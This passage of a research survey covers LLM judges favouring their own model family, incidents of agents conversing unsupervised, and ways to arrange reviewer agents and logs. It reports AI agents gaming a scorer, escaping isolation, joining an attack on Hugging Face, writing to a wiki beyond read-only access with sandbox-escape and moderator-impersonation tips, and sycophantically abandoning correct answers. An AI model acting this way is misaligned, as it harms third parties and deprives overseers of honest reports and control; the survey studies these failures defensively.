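| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. The obvious calculation makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi impartial, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The judges' average preference for their own family was 6.7 points, and it didn't shrink when the researchers also allowed for which answers two human readers preferred.

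That average slightly overstates what a judge adds for its own family. When the Yi judge favours Yi over Qwen, it also lowers the other judges' average support for Qwen, which makes the Qwen judge's support for Qwen look larger by comparison. A judge that adds t points for its relatives takes t/3 from each of the other three families, so the method reports 4t/3. An average of 6.7 points therefore corresponds to about 5 points added per judge.

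The judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Counting these as ties removes the effect of order, but it also hides any family preference in those pairs. The family preference was 21.1 points among the pairs with consistent verdicts. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this figure as a better estimate, because some judges were consistent much more often than others.

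*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same idea to self-preference in medical answers. It subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank outside judges give that answer. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is one place.

### Where little bias appeared

A judge has less room to favour its own answers when it is given the correct one. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave judges a question about a text, along with the correct answer and a model's answer, and asked whether the model was right. They counted self-preference only when a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. Excluding answers that matched the correct one exactly, this happened with 0.14% of Qwen2 72B's answers, 0.26% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 0.63% of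 Qwen2 7B's.

Ho and colleagues conclude that there was no self-preference, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.77%. That might be a real bias, or the model might be a lenient judge that also accepts other models' wrong answers. We can't tell which from the count, because it doesn't include how often each judge was the only one to accept another model's answer.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models respond unsafely to prompts that involve risks to children. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also among the seven models tested. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same whichever judge the researchers used, except when Gemini judged alone.

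Judges were more lenient towards models from their own family, even though the ranking was stable. In a regression on 7,489 verdicts that controlled for each judge's strictness and each model's safety, the odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge and the model came from the same family (e^−0.350 is 0.70). If an unrelated judge would reject a response 30% of the time, a related one would reject it about 23% of the time. This modest bias hardly affects the ranking because the models' failure rates range from 2.3% to 58.0%, but it could matter more in a comparison of two similar models.

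Even in raw scores, not all recent models favour their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work, GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own work 0.67 points lower, and a small Qwen3.6 model 0.90 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

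### Recognition, predictability and shared training

An early explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognise it. As Roytburg and colleagues recount, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found a correlation between models recognising their own summaries of news articles and preferring them. But something else could cause both. Recognition also doesn't easily explain the results of Awuni and colleagues, whose judges never saw their own text. At most, a judge might have mistaken a related model's answer for its own.

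*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) connects the bias to predictability instead. On this account, a judge gives higher marks to text it finds more probable. The bias would then extend to related models, since they tend to write alike.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges typically gave each fragment of a related model's answer a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an unrelated model's. Having a related judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35, but by only 1.12 after the researchers controlled for predictability. Much of the preference for related models is therefore associated with predictability, but this doesn't prove that predictability causes it. An answer could be both easier to predict and better by that judge's standards. A judge may also overrate a related model's answer because both models make the same mistakes.

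In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same lively style, with little change to their content. The bias of the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The wording evidently mattered, but rewriting makes text both less predictable to its author and harder to recognise, so the result fits both explanations. An experimenter could separate them by changing only the name of the text's supposed author. According to *Self- and Other-Labels*, such labels bias judges in both directions.

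Shared training data may explain why text from one model is predictable to a related model. Chen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, after which the models had self-preference biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' chat versions, trained on different data, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. The common training probably made the two models' answers more alike, leaving each with a less distinctive style to favour.

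### What repeated rounds would do to a small bias

Suppose one model drafts a text and revises it over many rounds, and a related model judges each draft. If the judge adds 3 points to anything written by a model in its family, it adds them to every draft. The bonus doesn't change which draft the judge prefers, and the final score is 3 points too high however many rounds there are.

A preference for predictable text would have a different effect, because drafts differ in predictability. The judge would tend to keep the more predictable draft each time, so the text would drift towards the wording that is most probable for that model family. Something similar happened in the paraphrasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, where keeping the most probable of ten candidates made the wording settle into a stronger cycle.

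Even a fixed bonus can build up if families compete. Suppose that a group of agents keeps a collection of equally good sample texts, and that the judge's family wrote a share p of them. In each round, a program draws pairs at random and the judge picks one text from each pair to copy into the next collection. If it picks its family's text in 53% of mixed pairs, the family's share becomes

p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × 0.53 = p + 0.06 × p × (1 − p).

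Starting from 50%, the share is 51.5% after one round, about 77% after 20 and about 95% after 50. This small bias would be hard to detect in a single round, but it would eventually remove most of the other families' texts.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured bias over repeated rounds in which a single model criticised and revised its own response. A revision replaced the earlier version only if the model rated it higher. The paper reports that this amplified the model's bias towards its own output. It doesn't cover related models judging each other, and Awuni and colleagues' panel judged a fixed set of answers, so neither study shows how a preference for related models develops over rounds.

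An experiment on that question would have to allow for chance errors in the scores. If an impartial judge rates ten equally good drafts with random errors of 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Repeated selection therefore inflates scores even without favouritism. The experimenter could run the same rounds with an equally accurate but unrelated judge, then have outside readers rate the drafts that each judge kept. Family preference would have grown only if the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores widened more for the related judge than for the unrelated one.

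## What has gone wrong when deployed agents conversed unsupervised?

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which agents talked to each other and when they stopped. Agents with email accounts or internet access can get into conversations that nobody planned, and several of these went wrong in 2026. The conversations didn't necessarily cause the failures. An agent that wastes money while talking to another agent might have wasted just as much alone, so it matters what the agents would have done without each other's messages.

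### Two agents in a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock and had email accounts, editable memory files, and access to the chat service Discord. At one point, two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. It then turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages and got them to write more, so the conversation hadn't been sustaining itself. The researchers call the shutdown an overreaction, and the only damage they mention is the loss of Flux.

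They then tried to create loops on purpose, using Flux and another agent, Ash, which both ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

| Request | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should watch its files until nothing changed | Ash found one change, waited and stopped | About 3 minutes |
| Ash should keep updating a file and checking its age | Ash started two background programs | No end set |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux | About 6 minutes |
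| Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question | They designed a protocol for coordinating agents | Disputed |

The first two attempts involved only one agent. The first ended cleanly, but the second left two programs running indefinitely, so an agent can waste resources even when it isn't talking to another agent. When a researcher asked Ash what would happen with ten such files, it correctly listed the problems, but it left the programs running and offered to build a larger version.

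In the third attempt, Flux began publicly posting its own source code to compare itself with its supposed twin. Ash worked out what had gone wrong but didn't intervene, and Flux eventually resolved the confusion itself. The cause was a problem with identifying speakers, similar to the mislabelled transcripts that made agents swap roles in Luo and Laban's experiment.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long exchange. Shapira and colleagues first reported that it went on for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and ended when the owner intervened. In the later web version of the paper, it lasted about an hour and the agents stopped it themselves. Even 60,000 tokens is a small amount, since ten Qwen agents used about as many to debate three or four multiple-choice questions in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

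Ash and Flux's conversation evidently led them to start work on a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. But the researchers had opened the conversation with a question about coordinating agents and required a follow-up question in every reply, so the result is weak evidence that two agents would start such a project by themselves.

In another case, a message from the agent Ash seems to have led another agent to accuse it falsely. A researcher had given Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the email that contained it. Ash couldn't delete single emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email program, and it later described the episode on Moltbook. The next day, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft. The conversation between agents probably caused the accusation, but not the loss of the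 email program.

Talking also helped some of the agents. One called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's instructions failed on Mira's machine. In a much larger incident that summer, agents also passed on what they had learned, but the results were worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were not working for customers, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

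The evidence on the messages' effects comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

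The agents were already trying to trick the program that would score their work before they began conversing. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat and found the board had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, but didn't have time to check the results in detail.

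| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The other agents' influence helps explain the attack, although these figures seem to show that a shared goal mattered more. An agent that wanted information about the scorer still needed a reason to look for it at Hugging Face, and it got one from posts on the board. An early participant asked there whether anyone had login details for the site, and another agent searched for some and found them. When an agent later discovered a way into the company's systems, a second agent confirmed it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from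 about 20% to over 90%. Their goal and training did not change when that message was posted, so neither can explain the sudden rise.

Messages also persuaded some agents to act against their own interests. Agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but could help the group learn about the scorer. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment because the result would save hundreds of others, and the volunteer's reasoning suggests it gave in. However, it had little to lose because it already thought its own run was spoiled.

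Occasionally an agent held back. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher for access to some data but first asked the board for consent, and ethical concerns stopped the plan. Most agents that recognised the attack as out of scope joined anyway.

The agents behaved alike partly because they were nearly identical. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent thought of setting up a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another had the same idea, apparently independently. The first clear case of copying came some eight hours after that. Someone who saw only the mailboxes might have assumed that the second agent copied the first. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted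 assignments from strangers. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope.

### A false belief that nobody could test

The project was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the scorer wanted. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would also check their methods and reject any answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers. Agents familiar with the board passed the belief on to newcomers as fact.

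The agents did correct other mistakes. Their virtual machines sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support when agents reported resets with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little data, and others quickly refuted the prediction. The agents could observe resets, but an agent that submitted an answer to test the scorer would have ended its run before it could tell anyone the result. This is what one would expect if whether a group corrects an error depends more on outside checks than on discussion.

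Agents posted 1,188 messages in the board's first three hours and 765 in the next three, so the number of messages didn't simply grow from exchange to exchange. Part of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. It is therefore unknown whether the activity would have levelled off without interruption.

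Conversation therefore probably helped to cause the attack, and at least made it much larger, but it didn't create the agents' tendency to cheat. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board. Comparing them with agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board would provide stronger evidence.

They also had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. One failed to say explicitly that a submission to Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. Another thought even this account might be too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The report may therefore be too charitable about the attackers' motives or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

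### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

In September 2026, independent researchers reported that agents had also been using a little-known German programming wiki as a message board. In their account, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the researchers counted "18,000 posts from autonomous AI agents" that identified themselves as OpenAI's. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.) According to the researchers, the agents' task involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to have read-only internet access. They found a way to write on the wiki, where they asked each other for answers and pooled what they had.

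The agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They averaged about five posts per name, so if each name belonged to one agent, long conversations between the same two agents were probably uncommon. The posts included ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and to impersonate the wiki's moderators.

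The programmer Simon Willison suggests that the agents shared answers because their tasks had a time limit. According to his timeline, they noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, and one agent posted a notice telling others where to look. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, but resumed briefly in early July.

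Here the conversation was part of the harm, because the agents shared answers that each was supposed to find for itself and filled somebody else's website with their messages. It is harder to tell whether the conversation made any agent more willing to break rules, because the posts don't include the agents' private reasoning, and an agent that found no answers on the wiki might have looked for another way to cheat.

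### What the cases share, and how often they happen

The agents in these incidents mostly discussed work, unlike Claudius and Cash during their nights of spiritual talk. None of the accounts attributes the harm to emotions or claims that grew from turn to turn. In the two large cases, later agents could read earlier messages and pick up a technique or a mistaken belief without having interacted with the agent that started it. Many of the agents also ran on the same model, and no person was reading along and correcting them.

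We can't estimate from these incidents how often unsupervised conversations go wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes failures that researchers were trying to provoke, and says it did not aim to estimate failure rates. Reuters reported that the researchers who found the wiki posts were searching for unauthorised activity by agents. They later added ten more websites to their report. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), most of these haven't been traced to any company, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. Some of the activity was small, such as the nearly 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki that Fortune (2026) describes. Several sites may also belong to one incident, so counting sites could overstate the number of incidents.

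Other cases probably go unnoticed. An agent that copies a right answer from another appears to have completed its task, just as agents that had abandoned their roles went undetected because the bookings were completed. There is also no public count of unsupervised conversations between agents to compare the failures with.

The closest thing to a rate comes from the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6% of them. But those 1,200 had similar tasks, mostly ran on one model and read each other's messages, so they weren't independent cases. By the formula used earlier for panels of reviewers, even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' behaviour would make them equivalent to about ten independent agents.

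## How should agents be arranged so that their agreement is informative?

The value of an approval depends on how often the reviewers would also approve faulty work. Suppose two reviewers always approve sound work and each misses a given error 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, both approve the faulty work 16% of the time, so a joint approval is 6.25 times as likely for sound work as for faulty work. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict, the ratio is 2.5, the same as for one reviewer.

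In a typical pipeline, one agent writes code or a report and others review it. The pipeline's developer can make the agents' agreement more informative in several ways, each with a drawback.

### Recording verdicts before any discussion

Each reviewer should write down its findings before it reads anyone else's. A reviewer that has already read another's approval may copy it, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it did. The evidence comes mostly from debate experiments, in which voting usually produced better answers when small models had revised their answers in isolation than when models had talked to each other.

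Hiding the agents' names may also help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues that removed the labels showing which agent gave each answer. For one model, a measure of bias due to identity fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

Recording the reviewers' first verdicts adds little work, because they have to read what they are reviewing anyway. The extra work comes in settling their disagreements. If the pipeline lets them discuss a disagreement, it should keep the first verdicts so that the developer can see which findings a reviewer withdrew and whether new evidence was the reason.

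### Choosing reviewers by what they miss

Models from different companies can still make the same errors, so the developer has to measure how much their errors overlap on work with known errors. The best second reviewer is the one that finds the most errors the first missed. If the first finds 60 errors out of 100, a weaker model that finds 50, including 20 new ones, is more useful than a model that finds 60 but adds only 12. The developer has to build the set of known errors and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

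OpenAI uses one underlying model both to write code and to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the company's agent led to a code change by the author, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The paper concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only the problems the reviewer raised, so they leave out any errors that the model makes when writing code and also misses when reviewing it.

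### Evidence that the author didn't supply

A reviewer that sees only the author's account can check little more than whether the account is consistent. Trębacz and colleagues compared a reviewer that read only the changed lines of code with one that could search the whole project and run it. The reviewer with access to the project caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In the web-shop example, the editor should get the original question and access to the order database, and should choose which weeks to look up.

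An agent's description of its own work can also mislead the reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of models that judge code, found that verdicts on the same code changed with cues such as an appeal to authority or a label calling the code a refined version. The study recommends testing judges for this sensitivity as well as for accuracy. A pipeline can remove such remarks before the review.

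Looking things up takes time and tokens, so an agent may skip it when another agent gets the benefit. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested this with a game in which an agent could earn a reward for its own task or pay to uncover a hazard in its partner's. Checking was always worthwhile for the pair, and Malenfant varied how much of the shared reward went to the agent that checked. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just too small to cover its own cost, and always checked when the share was just large enough.

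Other models more often made checks that would have left them worse off. Claude Fable 5 made 97.9% of these checks, and Claude Opus 4.8 made 46.3%. The prompts stated the payoffs, which ordinary work rarely does, so the rates may not apply there. Still, a developer can prevent skipped checks by having the program run the essential ones every time.

### Starting each review from a fresh context

A reviewer that reads the whole working conversation also reads every reason the author gave for its mistakes. Song tested whether withholding that conversation from the reviewer helps by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors under four conditions.

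| Review | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New session, with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The review in a new session given only the work clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not reliably beat a single review there. The first version of Song's paper claimed an advantage over the single review, which disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records couldn't be verified. The comparison with the second review is also imperfect, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English.

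A fresh session is therefore a sensible place for a second review. Song estimates that a review uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session. However, the reviewer has less information about what the author intended, and may object to something the customer asked for. Supplying the original request didn't improve the results in Song's experiment, even though it would seem to solve this problem.

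### How many rounds?

More rounds give an agent more chances to correct a mistake, but also to give up a right answer. Jittham (2026) tried to measure the second effect in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. Scaffolding is whatever a developer builds around a model, such as feedback loops and checkpoints. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was genuine.

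In the baseline, a model answered once. In the other conditions, it answered, received a further prompt and answered again. A "user" either asked whether the model was sure or contradicted whatever verdict it had given. In the last condition, the model had to list three reasons for its verdict and three against before deciding. Jittham measured sycophancy by how much the share of reviews judged genuine rose above the baseline.

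| Model | Rise after "Are you sure?" | Rise after contradiction | Rise after listing reasons | Right answers abandoned after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.5 points | 13.0% |
| o3 | 3.5 points | 11.0 points | 7.5 points | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.5 points | 14.0 points | 6.5 points | 24.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 points | 12.0 points | 6.0 points | 14.5% |
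| DeepSeek V3 | 3.5 points | 15.0 points | 7.5 points | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.5 points | 11.0 points | 6.5 points | 19.5% |

The last column gives the share of all 200 reviews. The average rise after contradiction is 11.2 points, although the paper states 12.8. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.6% after the neutral question, 56.9% after listing reasons and 54.2% after contradiction. Jittham claims that more capable models show larger effects, but in two of the three pairs of models from the same company, the model without extended reasoning showed the larger effect.

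The share of reviews judged genuine is a strange measure of sycophancy. The user disputed every verdict the model gave, so a model that always gave in would have reversed them all. GPT-4.1's share would then have fallen from 92.5% to 7.5%.

Counting abandoned answers is more direct, but those counts don't fit the other results. On average, models abandoned a right answer on 19.4% of reviews and corrected a wrong one on about 6%, so accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, twice the reported 6.3. GPT-4.1's figures are also inconsistent. It first judged only 15 reviews fabricated and later reversed 31 verdicts, so at least 16 reversals must have been from genuine to fabricated. That would have lowered the share judged genuine, but the paper reports a rise. These mismatches may have arisen because the first answers differed between conditions, though Jittham used the least random setting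 to prevent this.

The study therefore gives some reason to think that reconsidering without new information does harm, but its numbers are unreliable. It also used old models, and a simulated user applied the pressure. An agent might react the same way to a reviewer whose messages arrive as user messages, but Jittham didn't test that.

For a pipeline, this suggests that a reviewer should point to a specific line or failed test instead of asking whether the author is sure. The models changed between 4% and 11% of their verdicts after the neutral question, even though it carried no information. The developer should also limit the number of rounds. Because a limit can cut off a useful correction, any disagreements still open when the agents reach it should go to a test or a person.

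The last version may not be the best one either. In a March 2026 account of agents building web pages over 5 to 15 rounds, Anthropic reports that scores generally rose and then levelled off, but that the engineer regularly preferred a version from a middle round. Keeping every version makes it possible to return to an earlier one.

### Letting evidence decide when work is finished

An agent's approval is a poor signal that work is finished, even when the agent has noticed faults in it. In Anthropic's early runs, a Claude agent acting as evaluator would identify real problems in an application, convince itself they were minor, and approve the work.

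Anthropic's engineer then revised the evaluator's instructions over several rounds and gave the evaluator a browser so it could click through the running application. Before each stage, the author and the evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished feature had to do. One stage had 27 of these criteria. A stage failed if its score in any area fell below a fixed threshold.

The full arrangement produced a game-making program whose games could be played, while a single agent produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. But the full arrangement cost over 20 times as much, and it also included a planning agent, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator. With a later model, Anthropic found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that the author could already do reliably. The agreed criteria can also contain a misunderstanding that both agents share.

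Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, go further and remove private conversation between agents altogether. Their agents work on MewDesign, a commercial design product, and communicate only through records in the shared code repository. Each agent's job has six parts:

- a trigger, the condition that starts the job;
- a context, which the agent rebuilds from the records each time;
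- an authority, meaning what it may and may not change;
- a verifier, which supplies evidence about the result;
- a stop condition;
- a write-back rule, for recording what happened.

A person's approval and any test results apply only to one exact version of the code, so neither counts after the code changes. Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. For example, a server's confirmation that it accepted a request to install new software doesn't prove that the software is running, so an agent has to inspect the running system.

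Pang and colleagues audited 50 records on 26 work items from three days in July 2026. Five proposed code changes reached the approval stage for testing. Three went on to a test release, with evidence from the running system, and two stopped before that. In one case, a new version of the code appeared after the earlier one had passed its tests, and the reviewing agent refused to rely on the old results and stopped.

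That episode shows that the rule can work, but one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail. Pang and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors got through. They all work for the company, and the system's main designer did the audit. Some of the rules are only instructions that an agent could ignore. The main practical drawback is delay. One change took almost nine hours from the plan to a verified test release, including time spent waiting for people.

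Written records would probably have stopped Claudius and Cash from exchanging praise all night, because an agent in this arrangement starts only when there is a work item for it. Reviewers could still miss the same error, and later work could still rely on a mistaken claim in a record.

### Tracing claims to their sources

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for that last problem. The paper uses "belief" to mean a stored claim that guides what an agent does, whether or not the model believes anything. Before a claim enters memory or passes to another agent, a program examines the evidence for it and traces that evidence to its origin. The check would then show the budgeting agent that the 12% rise it found in both a stock plan and a saved note came only from the analyst's message.

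The program also compares the strength of the evidence with the pressure to accept the claim:

mismatch = (1 − q) × the larger of r and c,

where q is the quality of the evidence, r measures pressure from cues such as urgency, emotional language or unsupported repetition, and c measures signs of coordination between sources. All three run from 0 to 1. As an invented example, suppose an excited message has r = 0.8 and c = 0.2. With weak evidence (q = 0.3) the mismatch is 0.56, and with a matching database record (q = 0.9) it is 0.08. A separate check adds up small changes over time, so that an agent can't become certain through many slight increases without new evidence.

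Li and colleagues tested parts of this. In the most relevant test, an agent running on GPT-4o mini decided over four rounds whether to accept changes to its stored claims. Some of the changes came from sources with a shared origin, or repeated the same attempt at persuasion.

| Protection | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 | Additional good changes blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
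| List of trusted origins | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier based on sources | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without the checks on shared origins and accumulated change | 74 | 0 |

The last row shows that those two checks accounted for the whole effect. This is partly by design, because the good and bad changes had similar-looking evidence and sources. The researchers removed both checks at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

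In another test, the system prevented every attack that tried to make an agent pick a harmful tool, but so did a simple list of trusted tools. In a third test, on deceptive requests involving images, the system reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% while blocking 2.5% of harmless ones. The paper's charts of two manipulation scenarios come from simulations with assumed behaviour, so they illustrate the idea without testing it.

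None of these experiments involved several agents talking to each other, and the formula for deciding when to trust a group's consensus has not been tested. The system also depends on accurate records of where claims came from. If a summary omits a claim's source, the system can't recover it and has to send the claim for verification.

### What to log

People can spot trouble in a pipeline's logs before they know whether the result is wrong. The program should save the messages, each agent's private verdict after every round, every tool result, and the version of the work each agent had read.

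| Warning sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement falls without new evidence | Change in private verdicts since the last test result or lookup | An agent noticed a flaw in the reasoning |
| Superlatives increase | Words such as "ultimate" or "revolutionary" per 100 words, compared with the agent's usual rate | The result really is unusual |
| Phrases repeat | Share of five-word sequences that appeared in earlier messages | The agents are filling in a standard form |
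| A message fits the partner's role | Whether a classifier, shown the message without a name, assigns it to the partner | The agent is quoting its partner |

In the web-shop runaway, the first two signs would have appeared together. The editor and the analyst moved from a 12% rise to a new theory of consumer behaviour, and the log would contain no database query between those two claims. Claudius's overnight reply to Cash would have shown the second and third signs, since it repeated Cash's opening phrase and made the praise stronger. "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" would have shown the fourth.

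Simple counts have an advantage over asking another agent whether the conversation looks healthy, because a model that reads the whole exchange may adopt its point of view. But if two agents accept the mistaken 12% figure in the first message without ever disagreeing or exaggerating, the counts in the table don't change and the mistake goes undetected, so a log without warning signs shouldn't count as approval.

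The thresholds have to come from the pipeline's own earlier runs, using those whose results somebody later checked. When a count crosses its threshold, the program can pause the exchange and require a lookup before the agents continue. Stopping the work altogether would be too disruptive if most alarms have harmless explanations. It is also better to hide the counts from the agents, which might otherwise avoid superlatives and still accept the claim. Asking an agent to state its role in a separate field before each message can prevent some slips out of role as well as reveal them.

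### One pipeline under two arrangements

The following invented figures illustrate how these choices combine. An agent writes a long report, and the developer plants 100 errors in it. Two reviewers each find 60 of them.

In the first arrangement, the reviewers are copies of one model, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for dependent reviewers, both find 48 of the errors, each finds another 12 that the other misses, and both miss 28. They then discuss their findings. When only one reviewer has found an error, it drops the finding half the time, so the pair loses 12 of those 24 findings. Together they catch 60 errors, as many as one reviewer alone.

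In the second arrangement, the reviewers are different models whose misses have a correlation of 0.25. They report separately, and the program keeps every finding until someone has checked it. They both find the same 42 errors, only one of them finds another 36, and both miss 22, so together they catch 78. A test against the original data then catches half of the 22 they missed, bringing the total to 89.

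| Correlation between misses | Half of the findings made by only one reviewer dropped | Every finding kept | Every finding kept, plus the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 84 | 92 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 78 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 86 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

When reviewers give up half of the findings that only one of them made, the benefit of having different reviewers disappears. Choosing different models therefore helps little unless the pipeline also protects these findings.

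Adding the test to the first arrangement would raise its total from 60 to 80, more than changing the reviewers but not the discussion could. But this assumes the test is as likely to catch an error the reviewers missed as any other error. If the same model wrote the test, and the test caught only a fifth of the errors both reviewers missed, the second arrangement would catch about 82 instead of 89.

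Discussion could also do better than it does here. If reading each other's findings led the two copies to notice 12 of the 28 errors that both had missed, they would catch 72, the same number as if they had kept every finding and not talked.

The second arrangement also produces more work. Suppose that each reviewer raises 30 false alarms, that no two are the same, and that discussion removes half of them. The first arrangement then leaves 90 reports to check, 60 of them real errors. The second leaves 138 before the test, 78 of them real, so the developer has to check 48 more reports to find 18 more errors.
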